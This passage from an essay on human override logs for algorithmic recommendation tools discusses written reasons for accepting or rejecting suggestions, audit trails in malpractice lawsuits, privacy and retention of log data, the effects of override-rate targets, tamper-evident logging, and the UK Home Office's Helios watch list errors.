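Students who had to write reasons rejected more of the flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones, whereas measures against over-reliance tend to make people reject good advice too. In a third group, 32% of students used an option to accept all eight suggestions at once. Requiring a separate click for each suggestion therefore made almost no difference.

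The reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often gave vague reasons, such as "worth adding". Eighteen students rejected the invented theory only because it didn't fit their argument, while 14 mentioned that it might be false. A log would show all 32 as correct overrides, but an institution that used the 18 students' reasons as precedent would learn to check whether a suggestion fits the argument instead of whether it is true.

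The times in the table also show why a log's timestamps are hard to interpret. Students who accepted everything but had to write reasons took about as long as the more selective students who wrote none. A manager who treated two minutes as evidence of care would have judged many of the students who accepted everything to be careful.

How well the result applies to regulated work is uncertain. The task was ungraded, and half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. If only 10% had been flawed and students had accepted sound and flawed suggestions at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have chosen correctly 83% of the time when giving reasons and 76% when not. Accepting every suggestion would have been right 90% of the time. Tao and colleagues also can't separate the effect of giving a reason from that of spending more time. They didn't test a rule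 like the Home Office's, which requires reasons only for rejections, so the experiment can't show how much harm such a rule does.

Writing a reason for everything may take too long in a busy office. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 recommendations a day, rejects ten, and needs two minutes to write a reason:

| Reasons required for | Reasons per day | Writing time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 10 | 20 minutes |
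| Rejections and a random tenth of acceptances | 19 | 38 minutes |
| Every decision | 100 | 200 minutes |

Requiring reasons for a random tenth of acceptances takes little time and gives an auditor some acceptances to examine. The system should prompt for the reason after the reviewer clicks "accept" but before the decision takes effect, so that she can't predict which cases will be picked and can still change her mind. But sampling barely reduces the imbalance in effort, because an acceptance would still require only 12 seconds of writing on average, compared with two minutes for a rejection. The institution could come closer to equal effort by requiring one short fact after every rejection and a full explanation for a random tenth of both kinds of decision.

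### Audit trails in malpractice cases

Lawyers can demand logs in court, as they have in patients' lawsuits against American hospitals. The audit trail of an electronic health record shows who opened or changed the record and when. By 2016, most claimants' lawyers were asking for it at the start of a case, according to *Caution* (2016), an article for hospital risk managers.

In *Banker v Scherl* (2025), the Supreme Court, New York County, which is a trial court despite its name, ordered a hospital to hand over the audit trail for a patient's records. The patient claimed that his doctors had failed to diagnose and treat him properly. Under New York case law, he had to show "beyond mere conjecture" that the audit trail contained relevant information that he couldn't get elsewhere. He pointed to gaps in his records, inconsistent dates and a scan report that described him as a woman. The judge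 found this sufficient, and thought the audit trail would help both sides establish whether anyone had altered the records.

A vaguer request for an audit trail can fail. The law firm Marshall Dennehey cites a 2015 New York ruling that general comments about what a trail might reveal weren't enough to obtain it. Other courts have gone further than the judge in *Banker*. Bricker Graydon's *Kentucky court allows on-site inspection of electronic medical records in malpractice case* describes a lawsuit over a woman who died by suicide three weeks after a doctor prescribed her an antidepressant. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge ordered the health system to provide the audit trail and let the claimant's side inspect its electronic records on site.

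These disputes were about access and changes to records, not rejected recommendations. But a rejected drug alert is directly relevant to a patient's care, so a court could well order a hospital to produce the record of it too.

Rejecting a warning looks worse once a bad outcome is known. In the Boston intensive care units, 10 of the 11 injuries after high-dose overrides followed decisions that reviewers judged appropriate. A jury looking only at the log entry for an injured patient would see the rejected warning but not the roughly 800 similar decisions that led to no recorded injury.

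A doctor who accepts a bad recommendation can at least say she followed the system, so fear of a lawsuit may discourage correct overrides. Kentucky's judges similarly seem to have found it safer to be lenient when a recommendation supported them.

A hospital can reduce this risk by recording how often doctors rejected each alert and how often experts agreed with the rejections. This record would help a doctor who had rejected an alert known to be unreliable. It could also hurt the hospital if it showed that the alert was usually right and that managers knew doctors were ignoring it.

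The log may also be a doctor's best defence. *Caution* advises hospitals to check audit trails for their own benefit, because the trails may contain more evidence in the clinician's favour than a printout of the same record. If the trail showed that Dr 214 had opened the kidney results at 16:42, her six-second answer would be much easier to defend.

### Reasons written for the file

Staff who expect a lawyer or manager to read their reasons may write whatever will protect them. The anti-money-laundering specialist who always documented a decision not to report a customer may have been following good practice, but such a document is meant to defend the decision and may leave out the doubts a colleague would most want to know about.

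It is hard to tell from a log whether a reason is defensive. Some doctors who say they will monitor the patient presumably mean it, while others may choose that reason because it sounds responsible. The students in Tao and colleagues' study had no lawsuit to fear and still wrote vague reasons, so a vague reason may only mean that someone was in a hurry.

Hospitals can check some of these reasons. Dr 214's hospital could take 200 overrides logged as "will monitor" and count how many of the patients had a blood test within two days. If only 60 did, the hospital should let doctors order the test from the alert itself, and should not treat "will monitor" as evidence that the alert was wrong.

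Another remedy is to separate learning from discipline. The team that looks for faulty alerts would see the entries without the doctors' names, and managers couldn't use them in appraisals. Entries such as "I didn't understand this alert" may be the most useful to a hospital, and doctors would then risk less by writing them.

The separation can't be complete, because someone has to be able to identify a recruiter who keeps making exceptions for graduates of her old university. The employer could let a small team look up names when there is evidence of misconduct, under written rules that staff have seen.

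A hospital can reassure a doctor about how her manager will use an audit log, but it can't promise that a court will keep the log out of a lawsuit. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Is Metadata Privileged?* reports on a malpractice case over a child who died after brain surgery. The child's parent had received two charts that allegedly differed, and asked for the audit trails. A federal court in Illinois held that the peer review privilege, which protects hospitals' confidential reviews of their own care, didn't cover the audit trails.

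### What a log reveals about customers and staff

A short reason for an override can contain sensitive information. When a bank employee writes that an applicant missed payments during a hospital stay, the employee records health information in the bank's credit log. Auditors, software developers and anyone retraining the model may then see it, even if they don't need to know whose illness it was.

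The log can also help people find out who has looked at their data. In 2014 an employee and customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times the year before. He later asked who had done it, when and why. The bank refused to name the employees, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decided the case in 2023.

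In the court's *Pankki S* judgment (2023), the customer won only part of what he wanted. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a company must say when and why it consulted someone's data but doesn't necessarily have to identify its employees, because the right of access shouldn't harm other people's rights. Another Mondaq article describes a newer practice that protects staff less, in which a person can generally learn which employee searched for their data, with some exceptions.

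An applicant who asks a European bank about an override might learn that someone reopened his file on 3 March to review a refusal, but not who did. The bank should write its log expecting such requests. An entry such as "seems unreliable" would be embarrassing to disclose, and it is also a poor reason for refusing a loan.

Audit logs record the behavior of staff as well as customers. A bank may record response times to find out whether its tool is confusing, but a manager can use the same times to rank employees. Pressure from such comparisons may lead to worse decisions, as it seems to have done at the Chinese small-business lender when loan officers fell behind their colleagues.

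Restricting access is a fairly easy remedy. Managers could see results for a team, auditors could see individual cases without names, and only investigators could see cases with names. The bank could also store a reference to the hospital letter instead of describing the illness in the log. It would have to preserve the letter separately so that others could later check what the reviewer saw.

Companies also have to decide when to delete the log. Keeping it forever would expose customers to needless risk, and the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Other laws set minimum periods, such as six months under the EU's AI Act and three years in Colorado. A bank may need 18 months to find out whether a borrower repays, so deleting everything after six months would prevent it from learning whether its overrides were right.

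A fixed deletion schedule can balance these aims. The bank might keep full entries until the outcome is known and any legal minimum has passed, then remove the names and keep only the facts it needs for precedents. It would suspend deletion for cases in a lawsuit or complaint. The bank would also have to remove or generalise details such as a rare illness and an unusual job title, which together may identify someone even without a name.

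### Targets for override rates

Once a log makes the override rate easy to measure, managers may be tempted to set a target for it. A minimum rate can make decisions worse, even if it is meant to prevent rubber-stamping.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer overrides 50, and 40 of those overrides are correct. She has reduced the number of errors from 100 to 70. Her manager then requires an override rate of 10%, so she picks another 50 recommendations at random. Only about three of these will be wrong, so she removes three errors and adds 47:

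| | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0% | 100 |
| Reviewer's own judgment | 5% | 70 |
| After meeting the target | 10% | 114 |

She could also meet the target with trivial changes that barely affect anyone, such as cutting a credit limit from $5,000 to $4,990. The log would then show a healthy override rate, but the rate would no longer be evidence of meaningful review.

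A maximum override rate forces a reviewer to accept recommendations she knows are wrong. The alleged 1% target at naviHealth would have put similar pressure on staff. The Home Office says it has no target in either direction for IPIC, which is the right policy, though officials could still feel pressure from targets for the number of cases they finish.

Managers could instead insert wrong recommendations as tests, then measure how many a reviewer catches and how many sound recommendations she accepts. Reviewers may learn to recognise the test cases, so these have to look like ordinary ones.

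### Altered and leaked logs

An institution that fears a lawsuit has a reason to change its records. Electronic systems make such changes harder to hide, because they record edits as well as the final text. Psychiatric News noted in 2019 that claimants' lawyers were requesting these edit records more often, hoping to find something damaging.

A log may still omit important information. In *Audit Trail Use in Medical Negligence Cases*, the lawyers Maalouf and Abramson describe a medical practice whose first audit log showed that a provider had edited a patient's record, but not what the provider had changed. The lawyers pursued the missing data and say this led to a successful outcome for their side. An override log has the same weakness if it stores only the latest version of a reason. If a clinician replaced "alert is useless" with "will monitor" the day after the patient fell ill, the log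 would show only "will monitor".

The usual technical remedy for tampering is to let staff add entries but never change old ones. To reveal any changes, a program can give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later alters the reason recorded in an entry, that entry's code and every code after it will no longer match. Someone who controls the whole system could recalculate every code, so the institution should send the latest one each day to an outsider, such as its auditor. The institution can store personal details separately, so that deleting them on schedule doesn't invalidate the codes.

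None of this helps if the original entry was false. The program would faithfully preserve a reason that the doctor made up.

People could also use a leaked log to learn how to get past the reviewers. The Home Office argued that people could use details of how IPIC filters cases to make their own cases a low priority. The ICO agreed that this was likely enough to justify withholding the details. Privacy International objected that nobody could manipulate the system just by knowing what kinds of action it recommends.

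An override log reveals more than a general description of a tool. A money launderer who obtained a bank's log of cleared alerts could learn which explanations its analysts accept, and copy them. Restricting access to the log and recording who reads it both reduce this risk. A bank can still publish its override rates and the kinds of decision its tool influences, which would be far more useful to the public than to a launderer.

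### What goes wrong without a log

The strongest argument for keeping logs despite these risks is that errors last longer when staff have no proper way to record them. The Home Office's border watch list system, Helios, is a recent example. Like an override tool, it depends on staff to notice and report mistakes.

Before the Home Office introduced Helios in October 2024, a dedicated team corrected errors in real time. Under the new system, only the organisation that owned a record could correct it, and border staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, some staff may not have reported errors because they didn't know how. In the first ten days, others sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

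The Home Office had also told staff not to include personal information when they reported an error. The ICO found that this made it virtually impossible to supply the details needed to correct someone's record. People who matched an inaccurate entry could be wrongly detained for extra checks.

In October 2025 the Home Office introduced a temporary online form for reporting incidents. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* reports that the form identifies each case by a unique reference number, so staff could identify the right record without copying a traveller's details into the report. An override log could also use reference numbers in place of personal details.

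Restricted access and fixed deletion dates are probably the best first remedies, because they limit several kinds of harm without adding to reviewers' work. Keeping the use of logs for learning separate from discipline is also worthwhile, as long as staff understand that a court can still obtain the log. Asking reviewers to give written reasons for a sample of their acceptances would take more staff time, and the direct evidence for written reasons comes from a single classroom experiment. An institution could first try this with a random half of its reviewers and compare how many deliberately wrong recommendations each half catches.
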